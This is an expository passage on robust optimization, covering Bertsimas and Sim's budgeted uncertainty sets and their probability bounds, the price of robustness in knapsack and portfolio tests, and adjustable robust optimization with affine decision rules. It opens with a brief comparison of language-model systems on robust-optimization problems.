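The notes clearly help, and the same notes also help other models. They raised GPT-5.4's score on the random problems from 90.6 to 96.9 percent and Qwen3.6-Plus's from 81.2 to 88.5 percent. The second row of the table exaggerates the benefit, because Chen and colleagues designed those problems around the failures of the unaided model. In the third row, scores varied by 7 to 10 points between runs for both AutoREM and the expert prompt, so the 6-point difference between them is not reliable. All the tested models were chosen partly for their low cost, and the strongest models of late 2026 might score higher.

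When a problem is already in mathematical notation, ordinary software is a stronger competitor to a language model than another language model is. Packages such as ROmodel apply the duality recipe automatically, and Chen and colleagues obtained their correct answers from a similar package, RSOME. Language models are more useful when the problem is described in words. On 32 problems of that kind, AutoREM solved 26 (81.3 percent) and the best competing system solved 24 (75 percent).

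A counterpart can have a matching optimal value and still be wrong, because an error in a constraint that does not affect the optimum goes unnoticed. The search step of a cutting-plane method tests safety more directly. It finds the worst data for the proposed decision, which takes one small linear program per constraint for the sets in this benchmark. This would expose any unsafe decision, but not a safe one that is too cautious.

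## Budgeted uncertainty and the price of robustness, 2003 to 2014

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim devised the budgeted set, which Fischetti and Monaci used in their timing tests. They wanted a set that gave less cautious solutions than the box but kept the counterpart linear, so that the method would also suit problems with whole-number variables. They assumed that some coefficients in a constraint will probably turn out worse than expected, but hardly ever all of them. The modeller therefore chooses a number Γ and protects the constraint against every case in which up to Γ coefficients take their worst values while the rest keep their nominal ones.

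### The protection level and its linear program

In terms of scaled deviations, the budgeted set contains every vector with −1 ≤ ζⱼ ≤ 1 for each j and

|ζ₁| + … + |ζₙ| ≤ Γ.

The set contains only the nominal data when Γ = 0 and is the whole box when Γ = n. It also includes vectors in which many coefficients deviate a little, but using the budget on the coefficients that do the most damage always gives the worst case. For a whole number Γ, the protection level is therefore the sum of the Γ largest values among |w₁|, …, |wₙ|, where wⱼ = δⱼxⱼ as before. If w = (3, 4) and Γ = 1, the protection level is 4, compared with 5 for the ellipsoid with Ω = 1 and 7 for the box. Γ can also be a fraction. With Γ = 1.5, half of the next largest value is added, which gives 5.5.

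A solver cannot use this rule directly, since the largest values depend on x. But for a fixed x, the protection level is the optimal value of a small linear program:

maximize |w₁|u₁ + … + |wₙ|uₙ subject to u₁ + … + uₙ ≤ Γ and 0 ≤ uⱼ ≤ 1.

Its dual has one variable z for the budget and one variable pⱼ for each upper limit uⱼ ≤ 1:

minimize Γz + p₁ + … + pₙ subject to z + pⱼ ≥ |wⱼ|, z ≥ 0 and pⱼ ≥ 0.

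The variable z acts as a threshold. The constraint pays z for each unit of the budget, plus the amount by which each |wⱼ| exceeds z. In the example with Γ = 1, the threshold z = 3 gives 3 + 1 = 4. Following the duality recipe, the modeller drops the minimization and uses variables yⱼ in place of the absolute values |xⱼ|. The robust constraint becomes

āᵀx + Γz + p₁ + … + pₙ ≤ b,

z + pⱼ ≥ δⱼyⱼ, −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ, z ≥ 0, pⱼ ≥ 0.

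All of these constraints are linear. The derivation takes the dual of the problem of choosing the worst data, in which x is fixed, so it still holds when some entries of x must be whole numbers. The counterpart of an integer program is therefore an integer program with the same integer variables, and all the new variables are continuous. If the original problem has n variables, m constraints and l uncertain coefficients, the counterpart has 2n + m + l variables and 2n + m + l constraints, not counting simple bounds, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, *Lecture 11-12*.

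### How large Γ has to be

If more than Γ coefficients change, the constraint may still hold, because some errors are small and others are favourable. For independent, symmetric deviations between −1 and 1, the probability of a violation is at most exp(−Γ²/(2n)).

This follows from the bound for ellipsoids. Take a whole number Γ, let S be the set of the Γ coefficients with the largest |wⱼ|, and let r be the smallest of these values. (If r is zero, the constraint has full protection and cannot fail.) Let ηⱼ be the deviation ζⱼ, with its sign reversed if wⱼ is negative. By symmetry this does not change its distribution. The constraint can fail only if the total error is greater than the sum of |wⱼ| over S, which means that

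the sum of |wⱼ|ηⱼ outside S > the sum of |wⱼ|(1 − ηⱼ) over S.

The right side is at least r times the sum of 1 − ηⱼ over S, because every |wⱼ| in S is at least r. Dividing by r and rearranging gives

g₁η₁ + … + gₙηₙ > Γ,

where gⱼ is 1 for coefficients in S and |wⱼ|/r, which is at most 1, for the others. The vector g has length at most √n, so Γ is at least Γ/√n times its length. The ellipsoidal bound with Ω = Γ/√n then gives exp(−Γ²/2n).

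Bertsimas and Sim also proved a sharper bound. Let ν = (Γ + n)/2, let k be ν rounded down, and let μ = ν − k. The probability of a violation is at most

B(n, Γ) = 2⁻ⁿ [(1 − μ)C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)],

where C(n, l) is the number of ways to choose l items from n. When Γ + n is an even number, this is the chance of at least ν heads in n tosses of a fair coin. No better bound of this kind is possible, because n equal errors that each take one of their two extreme values reach or exceed the budget with exactly this probability. For large n, the bound is close to 1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Setting this to 1 percent gives Γ = 1 + 2.33√n, or n if that is smaller.

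| Uncertain coefficients n | Γ for a 1% bound | Share of n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 8.4 | 84% |
| 100 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 105 | 5% |

When a constraint has only five uncertain coefficients, the budget must cover all of them, because five errors are too few to cancel reliably. With 2,000 uncertain coefficients, the budget needs to cover only about one in twenty.

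In the purchasing problem, every item can add 0.2 to the total, so the extra reserve is 0.2Γ. With Γ = 30, the planner adds 6, and the simple bound on the risk of a shortfall is exp(−900/200), or 1.1 percent. Both figures match those for the ellipsoid with Ω = 3. Under the sharper bound, Γ = 24.3 is enough to keep the risk to at most 1 percent, which lowers the reserve to 4.86. This reduction comes from the better bound, not the shape of the set, because an ellipsoid with Ω = 2.43 requires the same reserve when all the errors are the same size.

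Like the ellipsoid, the budgeted set is a way to compute a margin, and its guarantee also depends on the errors being independent. Γ = 24.3 is not a forecast that at most 24 items will be expensive. If each item costs either 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, about 50 items will be expensive, and the reserve is usually sufficient because about 50 others are cheap.

### Comparison with the ellipsoid

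The two sets differ more when the errors have different sizes. In the earlier example with one machine and 50 small items, the machine's price could rise by 10 and each item's by 0.2. The table compares the extra reserves. Its last row uses the sharper bound for a guarantee of about 1 percent, and the three rows above it have a guarantee of 1.1 percent.

| Uncertainty set | 100 purchases | Machine and 50 items |
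|---|---|---|
| Box | 20 | 20 |
| Ellipsoid, Ω = 3 | 6 | 30.3 |
| Box and ellipsoid combined, Ω = 3 | 6 | 14.0 |
| Budgeted, Γ = 3√n | 6 | 14.1 |
| Budgeted, sharper bound | 4.86 | 13.3 |

The ellipsoid wrongly allows the machine's price to rise by almost 30, but the budgeted set rules this out because no deviation can exceed 1. In this example, the budgeted set does as well as the combined set and needs only linear constraints.

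The gap is not always so small. If a vector has length at most Ω, its absolute entries add up to at most Ω√n. The combined set therefore lies inside the budgeted set with Γ = Ω√n, and never requires more protection for the same guarantee of exp(−Ω²/2). If Γ is a whole number, the longest vectors in the budgeted set have Γ entries of 1 or −1 and length √Γ, so this set can require up to √Γ/Ω times as much protection as the ellipsoid. With Γ = Ω√n, that factor is n^(1/4)/√Ω.

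The worst case occurs when Γ of the entries of w are equal and the rest are zero. Suppose a catalogue lists 10,000 items, each with an error of up to 0.2, and a buyer chooses 300 of them. With Ω = 3, the budget is Γ = 300. The budgeted set then requires a reserve of 60 for overruns, enough to cover the largest possible error on all 300 items, while the ellipsoid requires 10.4.

An investment test suggests that the budgeted set's caution can also be useful. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, used 300 past monthly returns to divide money among cash and ten share and bond indices, then compared the portfolios' expected returns with their probability of losing money. If the past returns described the future exactly, the ellipsoidal portfolios were close to the best possible and the budgeted ones were usually too conservative. When they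 randomly changed every return by up to 1 or 2 percent, the ellipsoidal results became clearly worse, while the budgeted results hardly changed, even with changes of up to 5 percent.

Part of the reason may be that cautious portfolios react less to any change. Bertsimas and colleagues also solved the exact stochastic problem for comparison. Eight instances took about 5.2 hours, while 600 robust problems took less than ten minutes. When the data changed by up to 2 percent, at least one robust portfolio always beat the exact one.

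### What protection cost in practice

Bertsimas and Sim called the loss in objective value relative to the nominal optimum the price of robustness, also the title of their 2004 paper on the budgeted set. One of their tests was a knapsack problem, where the aim is to choose the most valuable collection of items within a weight limit. The problem had 200 items, with nominal weights between 20 and 29 and values between 16 and 77, and a weight limit of 4,000. Each weight could differ from its nominal value by up to 10 percent. The table gives the results reported by MIT OpenCourseWare.

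| Γ | Bound on the probability of excess weight | Value of the items | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5,592 | 0% |
| 2.8 | 45% | 5,585 | 0.13% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 82 | 0.0000005% | 5,408 | 3.29% |
| 200 | 0% | 5,283 | 5.50% |

Giving up 1.54 percent of the value reduces the bound on the probability of exceeding the weight limit from 50 percent to 0.57 percent. At Γ = 36.8, the solution keeps at most 36.8 × 2.9, or about 107, units of weight free, which is less than 3 percent of the limit. Removing the remaining risk lowers the value by another 4 percent. The total loss is still fairly small because, although full protection reduces the usable weight by 9 percent, the solver can leave out the items that are worth least for their weight.

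Protecting other knapsacks against uncertainty can lose far more value. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms and there are only two items, equal in value, each weighing 5 kilograms with an error of up to 1 gram. The nominal solution takes both. With Γ = 1 only one item fits, so half the value is lost. If the items are divisible, like sand, the loss is about 0.01 percent. The low losses in the 200-item test therefore depend on having many small items to choose from. Monaci and Pferschy determined the exact worst-case loss for both indivisible and divisible items in *On the Robust Knapsack Problem* (2011).

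In another experiment, the task was to choose 100 of 200 items at the lowest total cost. Nominal costs ranged from 50 to 200, and each had an independent probability of 0.2 of rising by an amount between 20 and 200.

| Γ | Rise in nominal cost | Fall in standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 9.3% |
| 50 | 13.9% | 25.8% |
| 100 | 20.4% | 32.1% |

As in the knapsack problem, the first increases in Γ raise the nominal cost least. The rise in nominal cost overstates the price of robustness, because costs in this experiment can only rise and the robust choice favours items whose costs rise less. At Γ = 100 this offsets part of the increase in nominal cost, but the average cost is still higher than without protection.

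Bertsimas and Sim also tested the method on a portfolio of 150 shares, with the same expected returns and error ranges as in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's example. With Γ = 0, the portfolio holds only the riskiest share, for an expected gain of 20 percent. As Γ grows to 17, the portfolio spreads across more shares. Between 17 and 40 it stays the same, with the amount in each share inversely proportional to the size of its possible error, and the expected gain is 16.8 percent. Just above 40, the portfolio switches entirely to the safest share, and the expected gain falls to 15 percent.

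This happens because a single share can use only one unit of the budget, so its worst case is 2.4 percentage points below its expected return, however large Γ is. For the diversified portfolio, every further unit of Γ lowers the guaranteed gain by about 0.1 points, and at Γ = 40.1 the two guarantees are equal, at 12.7 percent. The optimal choice then switches abruptly from the diversified portfolio to the single share, although the guaranteed gain changes smoothly. A modeller who wants a 1 percent bound for 150 shares needs only Γ = 29.5, well below the switch, and gets a guaranteed gain of 13.8 percent. Choosing a budget slightly larger than 40 to be safe would give up diversification for no useful gain in protection.

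PILOT4 shows the limits of the method. With errors of up to 2 percent in the uncertain coefficients, full protection worsened the objective value by about 7 percent, and accepting a small risk of violation reduced this loss very little. Many of the problem's constraints have only a few uncertain coefficients, and the first two rows of the table for Γ show that a modeller gains little by accepting some risk in such cases. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had found a larger loss with errors half this size, so the price of robustness also depends heavily on how a study sets up the problem.

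### Combinatorial problems with uncertain costs

Many combinatorial problems involve selecting elements, such as the roads on a route or the links in a network. The variable xⱼ is 1 if element j is selected and 0 otherwise. If element j has a nominal cost cⱼ that can rise by up to δⱼ, and at most Γ costs can rise, the robust problem is to minimize cᵀx plus the sum of the Γ largest values of δⱼ among the selected elements.

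Bertsimas and Sim (2003), in *Robust Discrete Optimization*, proved that solving n + 1 nominal problems with different costs is enough, where n is the number of elements. By the duality argument above, the robust cost of a selection x is the minimum over z ≥ 0 of

Γz + the sum over all j of [cⱼxⱼ + max(δⱼxⱼ − z, 0)].

Because xⱼ is either 0 or 1, max(δⱼxⱼ − z, 0) equals max(δⱼ − z, 0) times xⱼ. For a fixed threshold z, the problem is therefore a nominal one in which element j has cost cⱼ + max(δⱼ − z, 0), plus the constant Γz. For a fixed selection, the robust cost is piecewise linear in z, with breakpoints only at δ₁, …, δₙ. A minimum must therefore lie at one of these values or at zero, so only n + 1 thresholds need to be tried.

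The driver from the section on ellipsoids can serve as an example. Only route B and the road beyond the junction have uncertain times. The time on route B can rise by up to 2 minutes, and the time on the road beyond the junction by up to 5. With Γ = 1, the thresholds are 5, 2 and 0. The first row of the table shows the nominal times.

| Threshold z | Route A | Route B | Road beyond | Shortest trip plus Γz |
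|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 19 + 5 = 24, via B |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 22 + 2 = 24, via B |
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 25 + 0 = 25, via A |

The best trip uses route B and takes at most 24 minutes. As with the ellipsoid, comparing worst-case times at the junction would wrongly discard B. But here an ordinary shortest-path algorithm, run once for each threshold, finds the right answer.

The theorem implies that the robust version of a problem is solvable in polynomial time whenever the nominal version is. This covers shortest paths, minimum spanning trees and assignment problems. An algorithm that approximates the nominal problem within some factor can also be used to approximate the robust problem within the same factor. Other descriptions of uncertainty can make even simple problems hard. For example, finding the path with the smallest worst-case length over just two scenarios is NP-hard.

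*A Note on the Bertsimas & Sim Algorithm for Robust Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, by Álvarez-Miranda, Ljubić and Toth, further reduces the number of nominal problems to n − Γ + 2. If a selection has more than Γ elements, the best threshold is the Γ-th largest increase among them, which cannot exceed the Γ-th largest increase overall. Thresholds above that overall value are therefore unnecessary. If the selection has at most Γ elements, all its costs rise and the best threshold is zero. With 200 elements and Γ = 50, this leaves 152 problems instead of 201.

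Álvarez-Miranda and colleagues prove the same result when the uncertain coefficients are the weights in a single knapsack constraint. But if several groups of coefficients each have their own budget, the method must try every combination of thresholds. Three groups of 100 elements, each group with a budget of 10, would require solving 92³, or about 780,000, nominal problems.

Methods built for one problem can be faster still. In *Exact Solution of the Robust Knapsack Problem*, Monaci, Pferschy and Serafini sort the items by their possible weight increase, largest first. In any selection, the first Γ items count at their upper weights and the others at their nominal weights. The algorithm considers the items in this order and records the highest value so far for each total weight and each number of selected items up to Γ. Its running time is proportional to Γnc, where c is the weight limit,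 while solving n + 1 ordinary knapsacks by the standard method takes time proportional to n²c. Monaci and colleagues solved problems with up to 5,000 items.

### Solutions with few nonzero entries

Poss (2013), in *Robust combinatorial optimization with cost uncertainty*, objects that the usual rule for Γ can be far too cautious, because it depends on the number of uncertain coefficients in the problem and not on how many of them the solution uses. A network of 50 towns with a road between every pair has 1,225 roads, so the 1 percent rule gives Γ = 82.4. A route that visits each town at most once has at most 49 roads, so the budget covers every road on the route and the budgeted set gives the same result as the box.

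Constraint 372 of PILOT4 has the same problem. If all 27 of its coefficients other than the exact 1 are uncertain, the rule gives Γ = 13.1, but the nominal solution uses only seven of them.

A modeller who knows that no solution has more than 49 nonzero entries can partly fix this by using 49 in place of 1,225, because coefficients multiplied by zero cause no error. This lowers Γ to 17.3 with the same guarantee, although a route with 16 roads would still get full protection.

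Poss's solution is to let the budget depend on the decision. An earlier paper, *Robust combinatorial optimization with variable budgeted uncertainty* (2012), introduced this model, in which a function γ(x) replaces Γ. For a selection of k elements and a tolerance ε, the simple bound gives

γ(x) = √(2k ln(1/ε)).

With a tolerance of 1 percent, a route with 16 roads has a budget of 12.1, or about 10.3 under the sharper bound. Routes with fewer than eight roads gain nothing, since even the sharper bound requires full protection for them.

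The variable budget never gives a higher robust cost than the fixed one, and Poss proved that, when n is large, it can divide that cost by at most roughly n^(1/4)/√Ω, where Ω = √(2 ln(1/ε)). The same factor appears in the comparison with the ellipsoid because both compare a budget based on all n coefficients with a margin based on those in use. Reaching this limit requires nominal costs of zero and equal errors. In tests on shortest paths and network design with hundreds of variables, the variable budget reduced the cost by anywhere from less than 1 percent to 40 percent. In the earlier tests on knapsacks, it reduced the price of robustness by 18 percent on average.

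The uncertainty set now depends on the decision, but n + 1 nominal problems are still enough if γ is a constant plus a fixed amount γⱼ for each selected element. Selecting element j enlarges the budget by γⱼ, so its cost in the problem with threshold z rises by γⱼz. The square root does not have this form, so Poss first solves the ordinary robust problem and then replaces the square root with its tangent at that solution. The tangent never lies below the curve, so the probability guarantee still holds, but the protection is somewhat more conservative for much larger or smaller selections.

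An exact solution requires solving up to n(n + 1) nominal problems, each with a limit on the number of selected elements. This limit adds little difficulty to shortest-path or knapsack problems, but it makes the minimum cut problem, which is otherwise easy, NP-hard.

### Robust optima that are needlessly poor

A robust objective measures a decision only by its worst case. Several decisions may share the best worst case but perform differently in other cases, so a solver may return an inferior one. Dan Iancu and Nikolaos Trichakis (2014) examined this weakness in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*. They call a robust optimum Pareto robustly optimal if no other feasible decision does at least as well for all data in the uncertainty set and strictly better for some.

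Suppose a planner needs two parts. Only one supplier makes the first part, at a price between 10 and 15. For the second part, supplier P charges exactly 10 and supplier Q charges between 10 and 12. With Γ = 1, the worst total is 15 + 10 = 25 with either supplier, because the budget goes to the first part, whose price can rise more. Both choices are robust optima, but P never costs more than Q and usually costs less. Budgeted sets easily produce ties like this, since errors outside the Γ largest don't affect the protection level.

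For linear programs, a second optimization removes such choices. The modeller requires the worst-case value to stay at its optimum, picks one data vector in the interior of the uncertainty set, and finds the decision that does best for that vector. The result is Pareto robustly optimal, because any decision that was at least as good for all data in the set and strictly better for some vector a would also be strictly better for the chosen vector, which is a weighted average of a and another point in the set. In the example, the modeller might let the first price rise by 1.5 and Q's price by 0.6. The total is then 21.5 with P and 22.1 with Q, so the planner chooses P. The nominal prices lie on the edge of this set and would not have distinguished P from Q, because both totals are 20 at those prices.

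The second problem is no harder to solve than the robust counterpart. Tests in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* on portfolios, inventories and project schedules showed that the improvement can be significant. There is little reason to skip this step, but it only chooses among solutions with the same optimal worst-case value. If P charged 10.01, Q would be the only robust optimum and also Pareto robustly optimal, even though choosing Q over P would save at most 0.01 and could cost up to 1.99 more.

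## Decisions that can wait for the data, 2004 to 2026

A problem can have a solution for every possible value of the data and still have no robust solution. In Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's example from the first section, x₁ and x₂ are nonnegative and sum to 1, and the constraints are a₁x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + a₂x₂ ≥ 1. The coefficients are a₁ = 1 + s and a₂ = 1 − s, for an unknown s between −1/2 and 1/2. If s is positive, only (1, 0) is feasible, and if s is negative, only (0, 1) is. No choice made before learning s is therefore guaranteed to be feasible, but a planner who can wait to learn s can always find a feasible one.

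Many decisions can wait in this way. A retailer places the March order after seeing the February sales, and a grid operator sets the output of a power station after the wind has picked up or died down. Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues (2004), in *Adjustable Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, extended robust optimization to such problems. They divide the variables into decisions x that the planner must fix in advance and adjustable decisions y that can depend on the data ζ. The adjustable robust counterpart is to find a vector x, a function y(ζ) and the smallest number t that satisfy

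cᵀx + dᵀy(ζ) ≤ t and A(ζ)x + By(ζ) ≤ b(ζ) for every ζ in the uncertainty set.

The function y is called a decision rule. If the data arrive in stages, each decision may depend only on the data available when the planner makes it.

Some adjustable variables are not decisions, such as the auxiliary variables for surplus and shortage in an inventory problem. Fixing them in advance overstates the worst cost, as the section on solvable counterparts showed, and can also change the decision. Delage and Iancu (2015), in *Robust Multistage Decision Making*, consider a shop that orders stock at 0.5 per unit, pays 1 for each unit left over or short, and has demand between 0 and 2. With fixed auxiliary variables, the linear program's optimal order is 0 units, with a worst cost of 2. With adjustable ones, the optimal order is 1 unit, with a worst cost of 1.5. Adjustable variables also make equations usable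 again, such as the rule that tomorrow's stock equals today's stock plus deliveries minus demand.

### When waiting lowers the worst cost

Suppose a company supplies two shops whose extra demands add up to at most 1 unit. The company can stock goods at a shop now for 1 per unit, or send them by express for 1.5 per unit once it knows the demand. If it must also fix the express deliveries in advance, it has to provide a full unit for each shop, which costs at least 2. If it can wait, it delivers only where the demand appears and pays at most 1.5. With 100 shops and the same limit on total demand, the cost is 100 if it fixes the deliveries in advance and 1.5 if it waits.

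If the two demands could instead each reach 1 regardless of the other, waiting would not lower the worst-case cost, because both could be 1, and serving them would then cost 2 even with perfect foresight.

This is an instance of a general theorem, which the lecture notes *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* prove for linear programs. Waiting cannot improve the worst-case objective if the uncertainty is constraint-wise, the objective's data are independent of the constraints' data, and one bounded convex region contains the feasible decisions of every instance. The uncertainty set for each constraint must also be convex, closed and bounded. The theorem follows from the first section's result that, under these conditions, the robust optimum equals the optimum of the worst instance. The adjustable optimum can be no better than the worst instance's optimum and no worse than the robust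 optimum, so all three are equal.

The theorem applies only to worst cases. If express deliveries also cost 1, a company facing two independent demands would have a worst-case cost of 2 with or without waiting, but waiting would save money whenever demand was lower.

### Why the general problem is hard

The unknown in an adjustable problem is a function, and a computer has no general way to store an arbitrary function of many variables. The problem is also NP-hard, as Delage and Iancu prove, even when the uncertainty set is a box and all the data become known at once.

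Their proof uses 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem: deciding whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies N clauses, such as "v₁ or v₂ or not v₃". Each variable vⱼ is given a number ζⱼ between 0 and 1, and each clause an adjustable cost yᵢ. For the example clause, the constraints are yᵢ ≥ ζ₁, yᵢ ≥ ζ₂ and yᵢ ≥ 1 − ζ₃. Once ζ is known, the smallest possible yᵢ is the largest of these three numbers, which is at most 1. The total cost can therefore reach N only if every clause contains a number equal to 1. Reading ζⱼ = 1 as true and ζⱼ = 0 as false then gives a choice that satisfies every clause, and conversely, any such choice gives a total of N. A method for computing the worst total cost would therefore also solve 3-SAT.

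If the planner had to fix all the yᵢ in advance, the answer would be trivial, with every yᵢ equal to 1. The adjustable version is hard because its cost is a convex function of the data, and convex functions are hard to maximize.

An exact solution is possible when the set has few corners and the coefficients of the adjustable decisions are certain (fixed recourse). The modeller gives each corner ζˢ its own copy yˢ of the adjustable decisions and solves one large linear program. Any other point in the set is a weighted average of corners, and the same weighted average of the decisions yˢ satisfies its constraints because the constraints are linear. The set for two shops has three corners, but a box of demands over 24 periods has almost 17 million.

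### Affine decision rules

Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues therefore restricted the search to affine decision rules,

y(ζ) = u + Vζ,

where the solver chooses the vector u and the matrix V in advance. Consider one constraint, and let g be the vector of coefficients of the adjustable decisions. Suppose that the other coefficients are a₀ + ζ₁a₁ + … + ζ_La_L and the right-hand side is b₀ + ζ₁b₁ + … + ζ_Lb_L. Substituting the rule and collecting the terms for each ζₗ gives

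a₀ᵀx + gᵀu − b₀ + Σ ζₗ(aₗᵀx + gᵀvₗ − bₗ) ≤ 0,

where vₗ is column l of V. If g is certain, this expression is linear in the data for fixed decisions and linear in x, u and V for fixed data. It is an ordinary robust linear constraint with more variables, and the duality recipe from the section on solvable counterparts applies unchanged. For a box with every ζₗ between −1 and 1, the result is

a₀ᵀx + gᵀu + Σ |aₗᵀx + gᵀvₗ − bₗ| ≤ b₀.

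Each absolute value is the protection needed against one source of error. A fixed decision leaves it at |aₗᵀx − bₗ|, while with an affine rule the modeller can choose vₗ to cancel some or all of it. In a problem with several stages, the modeller sets the entries of V to zero wherever a decision would otherwise depend on data that have not arrived yet.

For the two shops, the rule "deliver exactly the demand", yᵢ = hᵢ, is affine and costs at most 1.5(h₁ + h₂) ≤ 1.5, so restricting the decisions to affine rules does not raise the worst-case cost. In the opening example, the same restriction removes the entire benefit of waiting for the data, because x₁ must equal 1 for every positive s and 0 for every negative s, and no affine function does this.

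The opening example also lacks fixed recourse, because uncertain coefficients multiply the decisions that wait for the data. Substituting an affine rule creates products such as ζ₁ζ₂, which make the constraint quadratic in the data. For a single ellipsoid, the S-lemma still gives an exact semidefinite program. For an intersection of J ellipsoids with a common centre, *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* gives a safe approximation whose level of conservativeness is at most √(9.19 ln J), or about 4.6 for ten ellipsoids.

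Affine rules also change which data affect which constraints. If a delivery depends on demand in another town, that demand enters every constraint on the delivery. A modeller therefore needs a manageable description of the whole uncertainty set, not just of the part that belongs to each constraint.

Control engineers had used linear rules of this kind for decades. As Delage and Iancu recount, Dimitri Bertsekas and Ian Rhodes had shown that, under some conditions, linear policies are enough to keep an uncertain system within given limits.

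### Inventory experiments

Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues illustrated their method on a multi-stage inventory problem. The documentation of RSOME, a modelling package, gives data for a problem of this kind. Three factories supply one warehouse for 24 periods. Forecast demand averages 1,000 units per period and varies seasonally between 500 and 1,500, and actual demand may differ from the forecast by up to 20 percent. Each factory can make up to 567 units per period. The warehouse starts with 500 units, and its stock must stay between 500 and 2,000.

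No production plan fixed in advance can meet these limits. Total demand over the 24 periods can range from 19,200 to 28,800, so the final stock under a fixed plan could vary by 9,600 units, while the warehouse allows a variation of only 1,500. Even with errors of 3.2 percent, the final stock would vary too much.

An affine rule solves the problem easily if each order can depend on all earlier demands. In each period, the factories make a fixed seasonal amount, plus the amount by which the previous period's demand exceeded its forecast or minus any shortfall. A forecast error then affects the stock for only one period, by at most 300 units. The factories cannot quite keep up with the highest possible demand at the peak, but making about 700 extra units in the first period covers the difference. This rule is feasible, and the solver can look for a cheaper one.

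A later and larger test in *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* compared affine rules with the best possible rules. The test problems had one product, ten periods, demand errors of 10 to 50 percent, limits on the stock and no unmet demand. With one product and a box of demands, a planner needs to know only the current stock to decide the next order, so dynamic programming can find the adjustable optimum by working backwards from the last period. In all 768 feasible problems, the best affine rule had the same worst-case cost as this optimum. The table compares this cost with that of the best fixed plan.

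| Worst cost of the fixed plan, as a multiple of the affine rule's | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 38% |
| Up to 2 | 23% |
| 2 to 10 | 14% |
| 10 to 1,000 | 11% |
| No feasible fixed plan | 15% |

Dynamic programming is practical here because there are so few quantities to track. The computation grows exponentially with the number of products, and four are already too many according to the lecture notes. Affine rules scale much better, but for larger problems the exact optimum often can't be computed for comparison.

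*Decision Support for Sales and Operations Planning Under Asymmetric Power* (2026) uses affine rules to represent how an agrochemical company can adjust its plans later. On the company's data, the model saved up to 32 percent relative to a benchmark based on current practice. The model also optimizes the volumes that the planners guarantee, so the saving can't be attributed to the affine rules alone.

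### A case where affine rules are optimal

Dimitris Bertsimas, Dan Iancu and Pablo Parrilo explained the perfect score in the 768 problems with a theorem about a single product whose demand in each period lies in its own interval, independently of the other periods. Ordering costs are linear, the costs of holding stock or falling short are convex, and each order has a lower and an upper limit. Under these conditions, some rule that is affine in past demands achieves the best possible worst-case cost.

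This is surprising because the best policy in such problems is usually not affine. It raises the stock to a target level and orders nothing if the stock is already above the target. Suppose a shop has 1 unit in stock, learns that its customers want d units, with d between 0 and 2, and must serve them all. Each unit ordered costs 1, and so does each unit left over. The best rule is to order nothing if d is at most 1 and d − 1 otherwise, for a cost of |d − 1|. The affine rule "order d/2" orders the same amounts at d = 0 and d = 2, but it always costs 1, with d/2 for the order and 1 − d/2 for the leftovers. Both rules have a worst-case cost of 1, so both are optimal in the robust sense.

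The affine rule is nevertheless wasteful. If all demands between 0 and 2 are equally likely, the best rule costs 0.5 on average, half as much as the affine rule. De Ruiter, Brekelmans and den Hertog (2015) found the same weakness in the inventory example from 2004, which has several optimal robust solutions. These have the same worst-case cost, but their average costs differ by up to 21.9 percent, and their costs for individual demand patterns differ by up to 59.4 percent.

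The remedy is to carry out only the first decision, wait for the next data and solve the problem again. De Ruiter and colleagues found that the differences became negligible when they did this. Delage and Iancu also recommend it, but warn that the planner must update the uncertainty set consistently. In their example, stock costs 1 per unit now and 4 later, and each missing unit costs 10. Demand in each of two periods is 1 unit and can rise to 2, but the two increases together can't exceed 1. The optimal plan is to buy 3 units at once. If the first demand is 2, this is enough only if the second is at most 1, as originally assumed. A planner who then allows for a second demand of 2 buys another unit at the higher price, for a total of 7. Buying 4 units at the start would have cost 4. The same problem can occur when a planner resets the budget of a budgeted set in every period.

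The theorem is also fragile. It does not extend to several products, or to limits on the total ordered over several periods.

### How much affine rules can lose

For more general problems, researchers have bounded the ratio of the best affine rule's worst-case cost to that of the best rule of any kind. The usual model is a two-stage covering problem such as the one with the shops. The planner chooses x now and y(h) after learning the m demands h, subject to Ax + By(h) ≥ h. All costs and entries of B are nonnegative. Bertsimas and Vineet Goyal proved that the ratio is at most of order √m when the only other restriction on x is that it is nonnegative, and that some problems reach this order.

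The bound is much better for budgeted sets. In *On the Optimality of Affine Policies for Budgeted Uncertainty Sets* (2018), El Housni and Goyal proved that the ratio grows no faster than log n / log log n, where n is the number of decision variables. Uriel Feige and colleagues had shown that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of a smaller order unless 3-SAT can be solved much faster than researchers expect. If it can't, affine rules have the best guarantee possible for any polynomial-time method on these problems, up to a constant factor.

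The proof builds a rule from two parts. Suppose each demand is at most 1 and the demands add up to at most k. Let OPT be the cost of the best adjustable solution, and let β = 4 log n / log log n. Leaving aside what the first-stage decision already covers, call a demand cheap if serving one unit of it alone costs at most β·OPT/k. The rule serves cheap demands in proportion to their size, which costs at most β·OPT because the demands add up to at most k.

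The rule covers all the expensive demands in advance, as if every one of them would occur, and costs at most (β + 1)·OPT. Each expensive demand costs more than β·OPT/k to serve alone, but the optimal solution can serve any k of them together for at most OPT. They must therefore share resources heavily, so covering all of them costs little more than covering a few. El Housni and Goyal make this precise with linear programming duality. They show that if covering all the expensive demands cost more than β·OPT, some group within the budget would cost more than OPT by itself, which is impossible.

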